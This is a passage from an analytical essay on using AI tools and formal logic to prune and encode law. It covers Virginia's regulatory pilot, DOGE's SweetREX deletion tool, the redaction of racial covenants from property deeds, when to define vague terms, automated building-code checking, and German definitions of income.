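Virginia's AI pilot began in July 2025 with a start-up called Vulcan Technologies. Vulcan had incorporated that April, won the contract about a month later, and had never deployed its tools at scale. Its software checks each regulation against the statute that authorises it for discrepancies, as Reeve Bull, then the office's director, explained in Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025).

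Bull's *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* describes how the tool separates requirements that a statute mandates from those that an agency chose to impose. AI can also flag requirements that have no legal basis, such as when a regulation cites a repealed statute or charges a $200 fee when the statute allows only $100. A government should want to find these errors before automating, because software would otherwise charge every applicant the wrong fee.

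The pilot also looked for rules that cost too much. The tool could produce a very rough cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds, or a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes, and it marked any figures it had guessed. It also compared Virginia's rules with those of other states. If Wyoming requires half as many training hours for some profession, with no sign of poor results, Bull would want Virginia to reconsider its own requirement. He may be right, but the longer requirement isn't obsolete, so shortening it is a policy change that someone has to defend as one.

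Ho and colleagues raise three objections to treating Virginia as a model for AI-assisted clean-ups. The state began using AI only after the manual review had essentially reached the target. Vulcan's method of classifying rules is neither public nor independently audited. And some of the deleted text may have gone unread, in which case removing it brought little economic benefit.

The defenders can answer much of this. Bull counts requirements as well as words, and reports that agencies streamlined over 35 per cent of the requirements in their regulations and cut over 49 per cent of the words in their guidance documents, saving Virginians $1.4 billion a year. *The Virginia Model*, by Bull and McLaughlin, puts the benefit at more than $1 billion a year, at very little cost to the state. *From First Colony to First in Regulatory Reform*, by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for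 lighter regulation, reports that 88,000 requirements were cut or streamlined, saving $1.2 billion a year. If any of these figures is roughly right, agencies can't have been deleting only dead text.

Bull says Virginia did better than earlier reviews because federal agencies could usually choose whether to change their old rules, and mostly left them alone. In his account, officials review the AI's output rather than letting it make the decisions. He has found that this is far faster than having officials produce the analysis themselves, so they can reach rules that nobody would otherwise have had time for. When the pilot began, StateScoop reported that some agencies had struggled to reach the 25 per cent goal, so there was still work for the AI to do.

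Bull and his critics agree that agency staff were essential, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much the AI added. Bull dates the pilot to shortly after the state reached 25 per cent, and the total later passed 35 per cent, so the tool might have contributed to as much as the last ten points. Ho and colleagues credit the manual process with the whole 35 per cent.

The savings are also projections made by the office that ran the programme. Americans for Prosperity says the cuts did not come at the expense of public health or safety. That may be true, but harm from dropping a safety rule could take years to appear.

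### The plan to delete half of all federal rules

The federal government planned a far bigger clean-up. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* obtained a presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the body that D'Souza had hoped would refactor the law. An AI tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 of them for deletion, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The goal was to cut half of all regulations by January 2026.

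At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the tool had already taken less than two weeks to judge 1,083 sections of the department's rules. An employee said it misread statutory text during that pilot. According to the presentation, the tool had also written all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A White House spokesman told the *Post* that no single plan had been approved, The Western Journal reported.

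DOGE also pitched HUD a tool called SweetREX, built on Google's Gemini model and named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued HUD and the State Department for records of how they were using AI. The documents it obtained from HUD describe how SweetREX would work. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would decide.

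This process was much like San Francisco's, except that the instructions to staff made elimination "the default case", according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Anyone who disagreed had to record the objection and the reasons in a spreadsheet. An unsure or tired reviewer could therefore approve a wrong deletion by leaving a cell blank, whereas in a safe repeal, a reviewer who is unsure leaves the law alone.

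SweetREX's targets included rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited business innovation, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). The tool was not aimed mainly at obsolete rules. Many rules that still serve a purpose impose such costs or limits, such as a requirement to fit smoke alarms, which costs landlords money.

DOGE's estimates of the time saved were also doubtful. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation must usually publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and give reasons that can stand up in court. DOGE estimated that people needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments, and promised to cut that to 2.4 hours. If the 36 hours were total staff time, staff would have had to read a comment every 1.3 seconds. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks,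 even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

DOGE no longer exists as an office, but other agencies still pursue its deregulatory aims, according to HousingWire's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on*. When FedScoop described the SweetREX documents in May 2026, it was unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules based on the tool's recommendations. HUD's inventory of its AI systems did not list SweetREX.

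The administration kept repealing regulations by other means. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) describes a July 2026 plan that targeted 702 rules. By November the White House claimed to have cut more than 400. The plan for 100,000 probably counted individual sections, and one rule can contain many, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the government was clearly far from deleting half its regulations.

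Finding rules to delete was probably never the slowest part of repealing them. An agency that has decided to repeal a rule still needs reasons, and AI helps only somewhat with those. The Transportation Department announced plans to have AI draft its regulations, but in one demonstration the AI produced a notice of proposed rulemaking that lacked the text of the regulation.

### New York's old laws and California's old deeds

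In December 2025 the Business Council of New York State, a trade group, was backing a plan to use AI to remove thousands of laws it considered outdated and unfriendly to business. Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) reported that Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, would introduce a bill to do so. The council's president, Heather Mulligan, called it a first step towards getting rid of "the junk".

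A trade group is a good source of leads, because its members run into obsolete rules that legislators never see. But a law can be unfriendly to business and still do what the legislature intended. It would make sense to show a trade group's list to tenants' groups and unions before the assembly votes on it, because they would recognise any law they still use.

California's legislature defined in advance what counties must remove from old property deeds. A 2021 law requires every county to find and redact racial covenants, which are clauses that bar people of particular races from living in a home. Many deeds still contain these unenforceable clauses. Santa Clara County alone had 80 million pages to search, according to Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025).

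Stanford's RegLab and researchers at Princeton built a model for the county that found 99 per cent of the racial covenants in tests, with no false alarms. Other counties, including San Francisco, have since adopted the approach. Los Angeles County is instead paying $8 million for a keyword search that should take seven years. The project shows how well AI can do when officials can state exactly what they want removed, but a racial covenant in a deed is much easier to recognise than an obsolete statute, because the offending words are in the text. In September 2026 the Stanford group published a brief on using language models to detect discrimination in local law, a task close to what Ginsburg's students did with the federal code.

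### Why counts of words and rules mislead

The number of words deleted is a poor measure of how much the law has changed. Ohio removed 517 lottery rules without changing what anyone had to do, but deleting the three words "within 30 days" from the deposit rule would let landlords delay returning their former tenants' deposits.

Removing duplicates is a partial exception. Deleting a second copy of the fire code doesn't change anyone's duties, but it helps automation because programmers have only one text to encode and the two copies can't become inconsistent. This benefit doesn't depend on how long the fire code is.

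Counting requirements is better, but the count depends heavily on drafting. RegData, a tool from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, measures the volume of regulation by counting words that signal an obligation. Suppose a code reads "A baker must label old bread. A baker must date the label." If an official merges the sentences into "A baker must label old bread and date the label," the count of "must" halves, but the baker still has to do the same work.

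Counting rules gives minor and major ones equal weight. The White House's budget office reported 646 deregulatory actions through October 2025, with savings of $211.8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found at least 17 actions through March 2026 that the government classed as economically significant, meaning an expected effect of $100 million or more. Most of the others were minor and affected small groups of people or companies.

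A year later, in November 2026, the administration claimed to have cut more than 400 rules and saved $1.5 trillion, according to Bolden's *290 Orders In 21 Months*. The savings were much larger than before, but the number of rules was smaller than the earlier tally of 646, which presumably counted different things. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that just one of its actions saved more than $1.3 trillion. That action withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them. If the $1.5 trillion includes this action, all the other rules together saved less than $200 billion. Finding this rule did not require AI, and dozens of states and localities are challenging its withdrawal in court.

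Numerical targets also change what officials do. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for each new one. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that such targets led agencies to pick minor or outdated rules for repeal and gave them a reason to bundle several new rules into one. A clean-up should remove outdated rules, but bundling lowers the count while making the code harder to read.

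A government that plans to automate compliance could measure a clean-up more directly by running the same compliance program on a few hundred real cases, such as past shop inspections, once with the old code and once with the new. Lawyers would then decide which answer was right in each case where the two differed. San Francisco's deletion of 140 reports would change almost no answers, while repealing the bread-box rule would change the answer for most of the city's grocers.

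## Deciding which vague terms to define

Repealing an obsolete rule also removes its unclear wording, but many of the rules that remain in force contain vague words like "promptly". Defining every such word would take years, and some are vague for good reasons. Vagueness is also easy to confuse with three other faults, each of which needs a different repair.

### Four kinds of unclear wording

In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that drafters use symbolic logic to expose ambiguous grammar. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, recount how he analyzed a section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may cancel a sale. Each of its conditions could mean "if" or "if and only if", so the section had eight possible readings. Courts tended to adopt only one of them, because other sections of the Act supported it.

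Allen later found the same problem in the word "unless". Take the invented rule "A landlord must return the deposit unless the tenant has damaged the flat." It has two readings:

```
reading 1:  if not damaged, must_return

reading 2:  if not damaged, must_return
            if damaged, need_not_return
```

Under the first reading, another rule could still make the landlord return whatever is left after repairs, but under the second, the landlord can keep all of it.

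Such faults can be expensive. Maine once exempted several kinds of work with perishable food from overtime pay, and its list ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". There was no comma before "or", so the exemption could be read as covering distribution or only packing. A dairy's drivers distributed milk but didn't pack it. In 2017 a federal appeals court sided with the drivers, and the dairy settled for $5 million, as *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes. Maine's legislature then rewrote the list with semicolons, and the new version exempts distribution from overtime pay.

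Better grammar won't help with a vague word like "promptly", because people who agree on what it means can still disagree about 24 days.

Two laws can also define the same word differently. American minimum-wage law covers anyone whom a business will "suffer or permit to work". For pension law, the Supreme Court decided in 1992 that "employee" has its narrower traditional meaning, which depends largely on how much control the business has over the work. A café's weekend helper could therefore be an employee under one law and not under the other. The meaning of "income" also varies between benefit programmes. Both definitions may be clear, and the legislature may not need to change either. The programmer just needs separate names for them, such as `employee_wages` and `employee_pensions`.

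Finally, two laws can conflict, as California's environmental review statute and its Housing Accountability Act do. Many programmers who encode law use Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language for duties and permissions that have exceptions. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that permits them. When two rules conflict, the program reaches no conclusion until someone states which rule is stronger. That is easy for the U-turn sign, which is obviously an exception, but only the legislature or the courts can decide which California statute is stronger, and defining the words in either one more precisely wouldn't resolve the conflict.

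Ma and Wilson criticise Allen for overlooking that uncertainty about grammar is often accidental, while uncertainty about meaning is often deliberate. A drafter can usually repair the grammar after finding out which reading the legislature meant. Before defining a vague word, though, the drafter needs to know why the legislature used it.

### Why legislators leave words vague

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation of why drafters can't remove all doubt. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that general words have a core of clear cases and an uncertain edge, which he called their open texture. His main example, which Genesereth borrowed, was a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule's makers didn't think of electric toy cars, so they never decided whether children's fun with them matters more than quiet in the park. Someone still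 has to make that choice, because studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the question.

Suppose the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That bans the toy car and allows the pram, but it also bans electric wheelchairs and doesn't cover a drone hovering over people's picnics. The definition leaves fewer doubtful cases but introduces a serious mistake.

Legislators sometimes have political reasons to be unclear. Joseph Grundfest and Adam Pritchard argued in 2002 that if a bill's wording supports opposite readings, both sides can vote for it and claim to have won. Their main example was a 1995 American law that requires investors suing for securities fraud to set out facts supporting a "strong inference" of intent to deceive. They called this wording ambiguous, though it is vague in the sense used here. Appeals courts disagreed about how strong the inference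 had to be, so a lawsuit might survive in one part of the country and fail in another. The Supreme Court gave its own reading in 2007. A drafter who had defined "strong" in a clean-up bill in 2000 would have restarted the argument of 1995 and might have lost the whole bill.

A legislature may also leave a term vague so that somebody has to look at the facts of each case. Australian copyright law permits "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, and lists factors for deciding whether a use is fair. A ten-page limit would be easier to encode, but it would let people copy whole poems and stop a scholar from copying an eleven-page chapter. The Australian Act does include a fixed limit for most published books, alongside the general test. Copying up to 10 per cent of the pages for research or study automatically counts as fair, and anyone who copies more has to rely on the general test.

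### Fair notice and equal treatment

The case for defining vague terms is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and should get the same answer whoever judges them. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to allow this. California, for example, used to require people who loitered or wandered in the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Police stopped or arrested one man, Edward Lawson, about 15 times in less than two years. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it left each officer to decide what identification was good enough.

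A program would apply the same test to everyone, but when a programmer has to pick the number for a word like "promptly", the software company may not publish it. A secret number is in one respect worse than a vague word, because a landlord can make a sensible guess at what "promptly" means but can't guess the company's number. A city that automates a vague rule should therefore publish any number its software uses, and there is a good case for having elected officials vote on that number.

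This argument is strongest for criminal penalties and for rules that people can't easily ask about in advance. It is weaker for a term like "reasonable care", which people can mostly apply from ordinary experience. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil law than in criminal law.

### When a definition pays for itself

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, compared the costs of precise and vague laws in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. In his terms, a rule settles what the law requires before people act ("within 30 days"), while a standard leaves some of that until afterwards ("promptly"). A rule costs more to make because somebody has to research the question and choose an answer. A standard costs more to use because judges have to work out the answer in each case and people pay for advice about what a judge would decide. Rules therefore make most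 sense for questions that come up often.

Suppose it cost $2 million to settle a definition of "promptly", including research, consultation and legislators' time, and the definition then saved the people involved in each decision about a deposit a total of $40. The definition would pay for itself after 50,000 decisions ($2 million divided by $40).

But a fixed deadline will get some cases wrong, such as that of a landlord who was in hospital. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and each mistake costs $1,500, mistakes cost an average of $30 per decision. The net saving falls to $10, and the definition needs 200,000 decisions to pay for itself. At 3 per cent, mistakes cost $45 per decision, so every use of the definition loses $5 and it never pays. The general formula is:

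```
decisions needed = cost of settling / (saving - error rate × cost of an error)
```

| Wrong decisions | Average cost of mistakes | Net saving per decision | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $40 | 50,000 |
| 1% | $15 | $25 | 80,000 |
| 2% | $30 | $10 | 200,000 |
| 3% | $45 | −$5 | Never pays |

With these figures, a definition can't recover its cost if more than about 2.7 per cent of decisions are wrong, however often people use it. So it is usually worth spending more at the start to get the definition right. Raising the budget from $2 million to $3 million to cut the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of decisions needed to break even from 200,000 to 120,000.

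The error rate in the formula should include only the extra mistakes that the definition causes, because officials who apply "promptly" case by case also make mistakes. If they get 1 per cent of cases wrong and the definition leads to the wrong result in 3 per cent, the error rate to use is 2 per cent, and the definition can still be worthwhile.

A state where 300,000 tenancies end each year would reach 50,000 decisions in two months and 200,000 in eight. It could take centuries for San Francisco to have enough disputes to justify defining "in the main" in its bread-box rule. A definition must also prove worthwhile before it goes out of date. If, after ten years, changes in banking made 30 days absurdly long, a definition with a 2 per cent error rate would need at least 20,000 decisions a year until then.

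Automation multiplies the number of decisions, because software can check every tenancy and not just the disputed ones. But a language model can also apply "promptly" without a definition for a few cents, so the definition may save much less each time. If the saving were $5 instead of $40, a definition that made no mistakes would need 400,000 decisions to pay for itself, and one that got more than one case in 300 wrong would never do so. Cheap AI therefore weakens the economic argument for many definitions. It weakens the argument from fair notice much less, because a landlord still can't know in advance how the model will apply the term.

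The formula also gives the same weight to a mistake that costs a landlord $1,500 as to one that costs a tenant $1,500, although the tenant may need the money for the next flat. Before settling on a number, a legislature should consider who would pay for the resulting mistakes.

### How much of a building code a machine can check

Researchers have measured how much law is hard to encode mainly by studying building codes, which specify many physical dimensions. Architects also already produce 3D digital models that software can check.

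*A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists four figures from earlier research for the share of requirements that a computer could interpret: 14 per cent in South Korean design briefs, 19.7 per cent in the fire-safety rules for houses in England and Wales, 32.6 per cent in the International Building Code and 47 per cent in British rules and guidance for healthcare buildings. The figures vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things.

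The 47 per cent comes from Soliman-Junior and colleagues (2021), who sorted 3,816 requirements from five documents. They found that 53 per cent could not become a logical rule. Of those that could, 99 per cent were of low or medium complexity. About half of the requirements were subjective, meaning experts could reasonably disagree about whether a design met them. For these buildings, then, requirements were hard to turn into rules mostly because they called for judgement, and only rarely because their logic was complicated.

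Even 47 per cent may be too high. The researchers counted as translatable a requirement that automatic lighting "should be considered in toilets and washrooms". A program can check whether a design includes the lights. But an architect who considered and rejected them has complied, and the program would still report a failure.

Zhang and El-Gohary, in *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis*, measured something closer to grammatical difficulty. Their software grouped 6,608 sentences from the International Building Code and one city's amendments by features such as length, nesting, cross-references and whether they contained a quantity. An extraction tool scored at least 95 per cent on the easiest sentence types and at most 80 per cent on the hardest. Language models have since become much better at long, nested sentences, so the 32.6 per cent figure is probably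 out of date, but they can't extract a threshold from a clause that doesn't contain one.

Zheng and colleagues also scored more than 150 Chinese building codes, which averaged 34.4 per cent. A clause that a computer can easily check, such as a minimum height of two metres for enclosure walls, gets one point. A clause that needs outside information gets half a point, and one requiring the quality of doors and windows to "meet the requirements for use" gets none. The score is therefore not the share of clauses that are easy to check, since a code made up entirely of half-point clauses would score 50 per cent. Definitions also get no points, so adding a useful definition could lower a code's score.

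### When several people encode the same statute

People who agree that a rule can be encoded may still encode it differently. In late 2020 Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley asked three legally trained research assistants to encode four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act without talking to one another. Each coder defined the basic facts, called atoms, such as "the purpose is research", and then combined them into rules. On average, two coders shared only 4 per cent of their atoms and none of their rules.

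The following week the coders spent two hours agreeing on the main atoms before separately encoding three other sections. The share of common atoms rose to 58 per cent, but the share of common rules rose to only 1 per cent.

Much of the disagreement was about names and layout. After the researchers tidied up things like capital letters and verb tenses, the coders shared 17 per cent of their rules in the first week and 39 per cent in the second. Some of the remaining differences were about the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose, while another separated the two, as an Australian court had done.

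These scores compare the text of the programs, not their answers. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another can split it in two, so the rules don't match even though the programs always give the same answer. But answers can also differ. In one experiment, 52 programmers automated enforcement of a speed limit, and the number of tickets their programs issued for the same drive varied widely.

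*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested a more detailed method on eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The students learned to identify each provision's subject, verb and object, decide whether it created a duty or a permission, and work out its if-then structure before writing code. While researchers monitored them, 87 per cent of the two groups' rules matched. When the groups worked alone, 18 per cent matched, or 37.5 per cent counting rules that were written differently but had the same meaning.

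Some of the improvement in both experiments may have come from easier law rather than from training and supervision. The groups in Dhaka worked alone mainly on exceptions that depend on whether a use is "fair", and under supervision on sections that mostly list the owner's rights. The Australian coders had also encoded the fair-dealing exceptions first, before their meeting. The supervisors in Dhaka could also have nudged both groups towards the same answer.

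Cristani and colleagues point out that coders also disagree because they leave out what seems obvious to them. If a rule forbids running in a quiet area, one coder may assume that it can't apply to someone in a wheelchair and never write that down, so the program won't take it into account. They recommend a shared glossary and repeated tests on example cases until the number of errors is acceptably low.

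*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* repeats an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder can encode four or five pages of law a day, and that many burn out. At that speed, one person would need about six to eight years to encode New Jersey's unemployment regulations, and the rules would keep changing in the meantime.

### What language models have changed

Language models have made code much easier to write. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) reported that a model could translate the data-breach laws of 13 American states into Python that passed 89.4 per cent of the paper's tests. One of these laws, Maryland's, lets a company delay telling customers about a breach if the police ask it to. Once the police no longer object, the company must notify customers "as soon as reasonably practicable".

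The researchers' example of an encoded provision keeps that phrase word for word, as text attached to the duty. The tests check whether the code correctly records who has which duty and under what conditions, so a program could pass them all and still be unable to determine whether a notice was late. Keeping a vague phrase as text is sensible, provided that the program's users know the phrase is still unresolved.

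Automated checking of building rules has advanced further. In early 2025, a review by Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) still described a highly automated checker for a wide range of regulations as a distant goal. By July 2026, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had produced accurate checkers for ten rules from real codes of practice, which they describe in *ARCHER*. Building projects in Singapore must satisfy thousands of rules.

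Experts first turn each rule into a flow chart that settles every legal question, and mark the correct verdicts on a sample building model. AI agents then write a checking program, run it on the sample and revise it until its verdicts match the experts'. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the finished programs' verdicts matched the experts' 97.6 per cent of the time on new building models, at a computing cost of about $4.59 per rule. Averaged over four language models, this method scored 85 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when there was no sample to check the programs against.

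The $4.59 does not include the experts' time, which is presumably now most of the cost. The experts also interpreted the rules before the AI started, so these results are little evidence of how well a model would interpret them by itself.

The *ARCHER* experiments also show that a rule can be ambiguous even when it gives exact numbers. One rule requires parking bays to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. If a column sticks out into a bay, a program could measure between the painted lines or only the clear space. Anand and colleagues found that each of four reasonable ways to measure a bay failed in some situations, and none could handle the column. The experts know what the rule is for but may not follow the geometry in the code, while the programmers have the opposite problem.

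The checkers can therefore return "manual check" as well as pass, fail, not applicable or an alert for faults in the building model. For instance, they send any bay longer than 10 metres to a person, because the length is probably a drawing mistake.

The sample buildings matter because incorrect code often runs without errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes four legal statements that GPT-4, a model from 2023, translated into code. Three translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those imposed duties on the wrong people. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but catching the rest still requires running the code on cases where people already know the answer.

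### Sorting the terms

Encoding now takes little effort, so a government can use it to find out which vague words cause disagreement. Two teams, or two different language models, can encode the same sections separately and run both programs on a few hundred past cases. If a vague word leads to different answers, the government should decide whether to define it. The other vague words can wait. Lawyers should also check a sample of the cases where the programs agree, because two models may misread a word in the same way.

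For each word that causes trouble, the government can then ask these questions in order:

1. Is the problem really vagueness? If it is grammar, redraft the sentence. If two laws define a word differently, give the two meanings different names in the software. If two laws conflict, ask the legislature which one prevails.
2. Did the legislature leave the word vague as a compromise, and do people still disagree about it? A rejected amendment that would have defined the word is good evidence. If so, leave it alone, unless it exposes people to criminal penalties without fair notice.
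3. Will the word come up often enough to repay the cost of defining it? If not, leave it alone.
4. Would a fixed test give the right answer in nearly every past case? If not, send the doubtful cases to a person.
5. Will the right test stay the same for many years? If so, define the word in the statute. If it depends on technology, prices or scientific evidence, delegate the definition to an agency that can update it.

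"Promptly" in the deposit rule probably reaches the last question and gets a definition, since returning money is unlikely to become much slower. An agency should probably decide what counts as "adequate" security for customers' data, because a list of approved methods would soon be out of date. A person needs to judge most of the harder cases of "fair dealing." "In the main" can stay until the city repeals the bread-box rule.

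In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. The Court accepted that Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a particular term. A federal statute that leaves a definition to an agency should therefore name both the term and the agency.

When a vague term is left undefined, the program should tell the user that the law doesn't settle the question, and show the wording and any relevant court decisions, rather than guess.

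Sending cases to a person is only realistic if there aren't too many of them. Most vague words have clear cases, as Hart pointed out, and software can decide those. A state that couldn't agree on a deadline for returning deposits might have its software pass any deposit returned within 14 days, fail any returned after 60, and refer the rest to officials. If 5 per cent of its 300,000 tenancies a year fell in between, officials would have 15,000 cases to judge. At 20 minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. After a year or two, the legislature could see from their decisions how long a delay people tend to accept.

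## Writing definitions that a machine can apply

A legislature only has to choose a number of days to define "promptly". "Income" is much harder to define because dozens of laws already define it in different ways. A program that calculates a benefit can apply any one of these definitions, but it often has to get its income figures from an agency that uses a different one.

### One parent, four incomes

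*Digital Public Service Provision Needs Digitally Compatible Law* (2021) compares the definitions of income in six areas of German law. Achtert, Engelke and colleagues wrote it for the Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that checks what new federal rules will cost people and authorities.

For example, a parent might earn €3,000 a month before deductions, pay €300 into a pension and €400 to a separated spouse, and spend €200 on school fees. The table applies the deductions from the comparison to this parent's income, ignoring caps and all other details.

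| Law | What it deducts | "Income" |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Pension, spouse, school fees | €2,100 |
| Basic security benefit and supplementary child allowance | Pension, spouse | €2,300 |
| Parental allowance and student aid | Pension | €2,700 |
| Integration assistance for people with disabilities | None of these | €3,000 |

Most of these differences have a reason. Tax law is meant to charge people according to what they can afford, so it allows many deductions. The basic security benefit is a last resort for people who cannot support themselves, so it counts nearly all the money they receive. The parental allowance replaces pay that a parent gives up to look after a baby, so it counts earnings from work but not rental income, which the parent still receives.

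The laws also differ in how they define the word. Income tax and the basic security benefit each have a complete definition. The supplementary child allowance adopts the definition used for the basic security benefit. The parental allowance and student aid start from tax law and then add or remove items. These two are awkward to program because when parliament changes a deduction in the tax code, it may also change some students' aid without having discussed the effect on them.

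### Building income from shared parts

Achtert and colleagues rejected a single definition for every law as a remedy, because laws with different purposes have to count different things. In 2024 the Bundestag's research service likewise reported that experts considered a uniform definition impossible within Germany's existing tax and benefit system.

The council's report proposes sharing the parts instead. Nearly all the definitions it examined have the same structure:

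```
income = gains - exempt gains - costs of earning - private expenses
```

Each of the four parts is a module, which divides into smaller ones. Private expenses, for example, include a person's expenses for themselves, which in turn include pension contributions. Every small module gets one name and one meaning in all laws, and each law then lists the modules it needs:

```
income_basic_security     = gross_pay - pension - spouse_maintenance
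income_parental_allowance = gross_pay - pension
```

The two totals still differ, but an authority that already knows the parent's gross pay can pass it on, so the parent doesn't have to prove it twice. A data dictionary would record what each module means, which authority is responsible for it and which register holds the figure.

German pension insurers can already use a system called rvBEA to request pay data from employers in a standard record with 74 fields. A project called ELFE aims to let new parents claim several benefits together, since authorities already hold, in principle, all the data needed for a parental allowance claim. But Germany has several hundred registers and tens of thousands of specialised IT procedures, most of which were built separately, and a field called "income" can mean something different in each.

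Achtert and colleagues propose that parliament start by giving the same component the same name wherever it occurs. This need not change anyone's entitlement. Laws could then refer to each other's modules where no special rule is needed. Finally, parliament could replace some individual calculations with typical amounts. The parental allowance already does this by deducting flat rates for social insurance instead of each parent's actual contributions.

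Before drafters can use the term "gross pay" for amounts in two different laws, they have to check whether both laws include tips, company cars and holiday bonuses. If one law counts the car and the other doesn't, the drafters need two modules or a change in the law.

Flat rates spare people a lot of paperwork, but anyone whose real costs are above the flat rate loses money. Achtert and colleagues argue that too much fairness in individual cases makes forms so complicated that people entitled to a benefit never apply. The Sozialverband VdK, a large German association that campaigns on social benefits, supports simplification in general but fears that flat rates will threaten help with individual needs.

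### Why one definition moves money

Suppose a country wants its student aid to use the same definition of income as its basic security benefit. Student aid pays €400 a month, less 20 per cent of the family's income above €1,500. The parent in the table has an income of €2,700 under the old definition, so the family gets €160. Under the new definition the parent's income is €2,300, so the family gets €240.

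This family is €80 a month better off, although nobody has raised student aid. If 1,000 of the 10,000 families on student aid are in the same position, the new definition costs €80,000 a month. The government can pay that, or it can keep spending level by cutting everyone's aid by €8 a month, in which case 9,000 families lose €8 and 1,000 gain €72. It could also harmonise in the other direction and stop deducting payments to a spouse from either benefit, which would hurt people on the basic security benefit. Every option takes money from taxpayers or claimants, so elected politicians should choose between them.

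Researchers in Germany have estimated the effects of a larger change of this kind. In January 2026 a government commission recommended merging the basic security benefit, social assistance, housing benefit and the supplementary child allowance into one system with a largely uniform definition of income. Two research institutes, IAB and ifo, simulated 84 variants of such reforms for the social affairs ministry. *Neue Sozialleistung statt Wohngeld und Kinderzuschlag*, an article on a website for benefit claimants, reports that a full merger would lower the average income of affected households by 0.6 to 4.7 per cent, depending on the variant.

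Pensioners on housing benefit would be among those most likely to be worse off. The new system would let people keep more of what they earn, which doesn't help a pensioner with no earnings. In one version, which abolished the two smaller benefits without improving the rules on earnings, a model family with two children lost up to €1,000 a month at certain levels of pay. Versions with allowances better matched to household size were more favourable. These results are for whole new benefit systems, so changing only the definition of income would have a smaller effect.

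The commission knew about the problem. Its report, *Empfehlungen der Kommission zur Sozialstaatsreform* (social affairs ministry, BMAS, 2026), notes that recommending cuts or increases in benefits was outside the commission's remit. The commission wants the new system to avoid systematic losses for people now on housing benefit or the child allowance, especially pensioners and families. The simplest way to unify a definition without leaving anyone worse off is to extend the most generous version to everyone, but that costs money, and the commission made all its proposals subject to funding.

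### What Germany has enacted

More than five years after the council's report, the modular definition of income is still a proposal. The 2026 commission repeated it as the sixth of its 26 recommendations. The commission also said the state should harmonise other terms, including "household" and "single parent". Whether someone counts as a single parent depends on marital status in some German laws, and on living arrangements or a registered address in others.

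*Umsetzung der KSR-Empfehlungen*, a set of planning slides published by the news service Table.Briefings, sorts the recommendations by how soon the government could act on them. The slides list modular income among the "further recommendations" rather than in the quick bill, and suggest only that ministries might implement or examine these further recommendations in various contexts.

The quick bill is not yet law. In mid-November 2026, ministries were still negotiating a 163-page draft, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sozialleistungen sollen künftig unkomplizierter an Bedürftige fließen* (2026). The bill would drop some application and proof requirements, replace exact calculations with flat rates, and stop authorities from reclaiming small overpayments. According to the slides, it should reach the cabinet in January 2027 and parliament later that year.

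The draft does change one detail of what counts as income, or at least when it counts. If a claimant gets a refund of heating or service charges, the authority can currently count it only in the month after it arrives. The draft would spread it over several months, according to *Bürgergeld und Grundsicherung* (2026), a critical article on the same claimants' website. Under the present rule, a claimant who gets €500 a month towards housing and receives an €800 refund loses one month's €500, and the other €300 doesn't count. If the refund were spread over four months at €200 each, the whole €800 would count and she would be €300 worse off. Such cases are rare, but the change would alter her entitlement even though the refund and the benefit rate stay the same.

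The council also wanted a compulsory check of whether each new bill is fit for digital use, and Germany has since introduced one. The form that drafters fill in, Digitalcheck's *Dokumentation der Digitaltauglichkeit*, includes a section on how authorities can reuse data only if the law is uniform. This should slow the growth of new definitions, but it doesn't change existing ones.

### Robodebt

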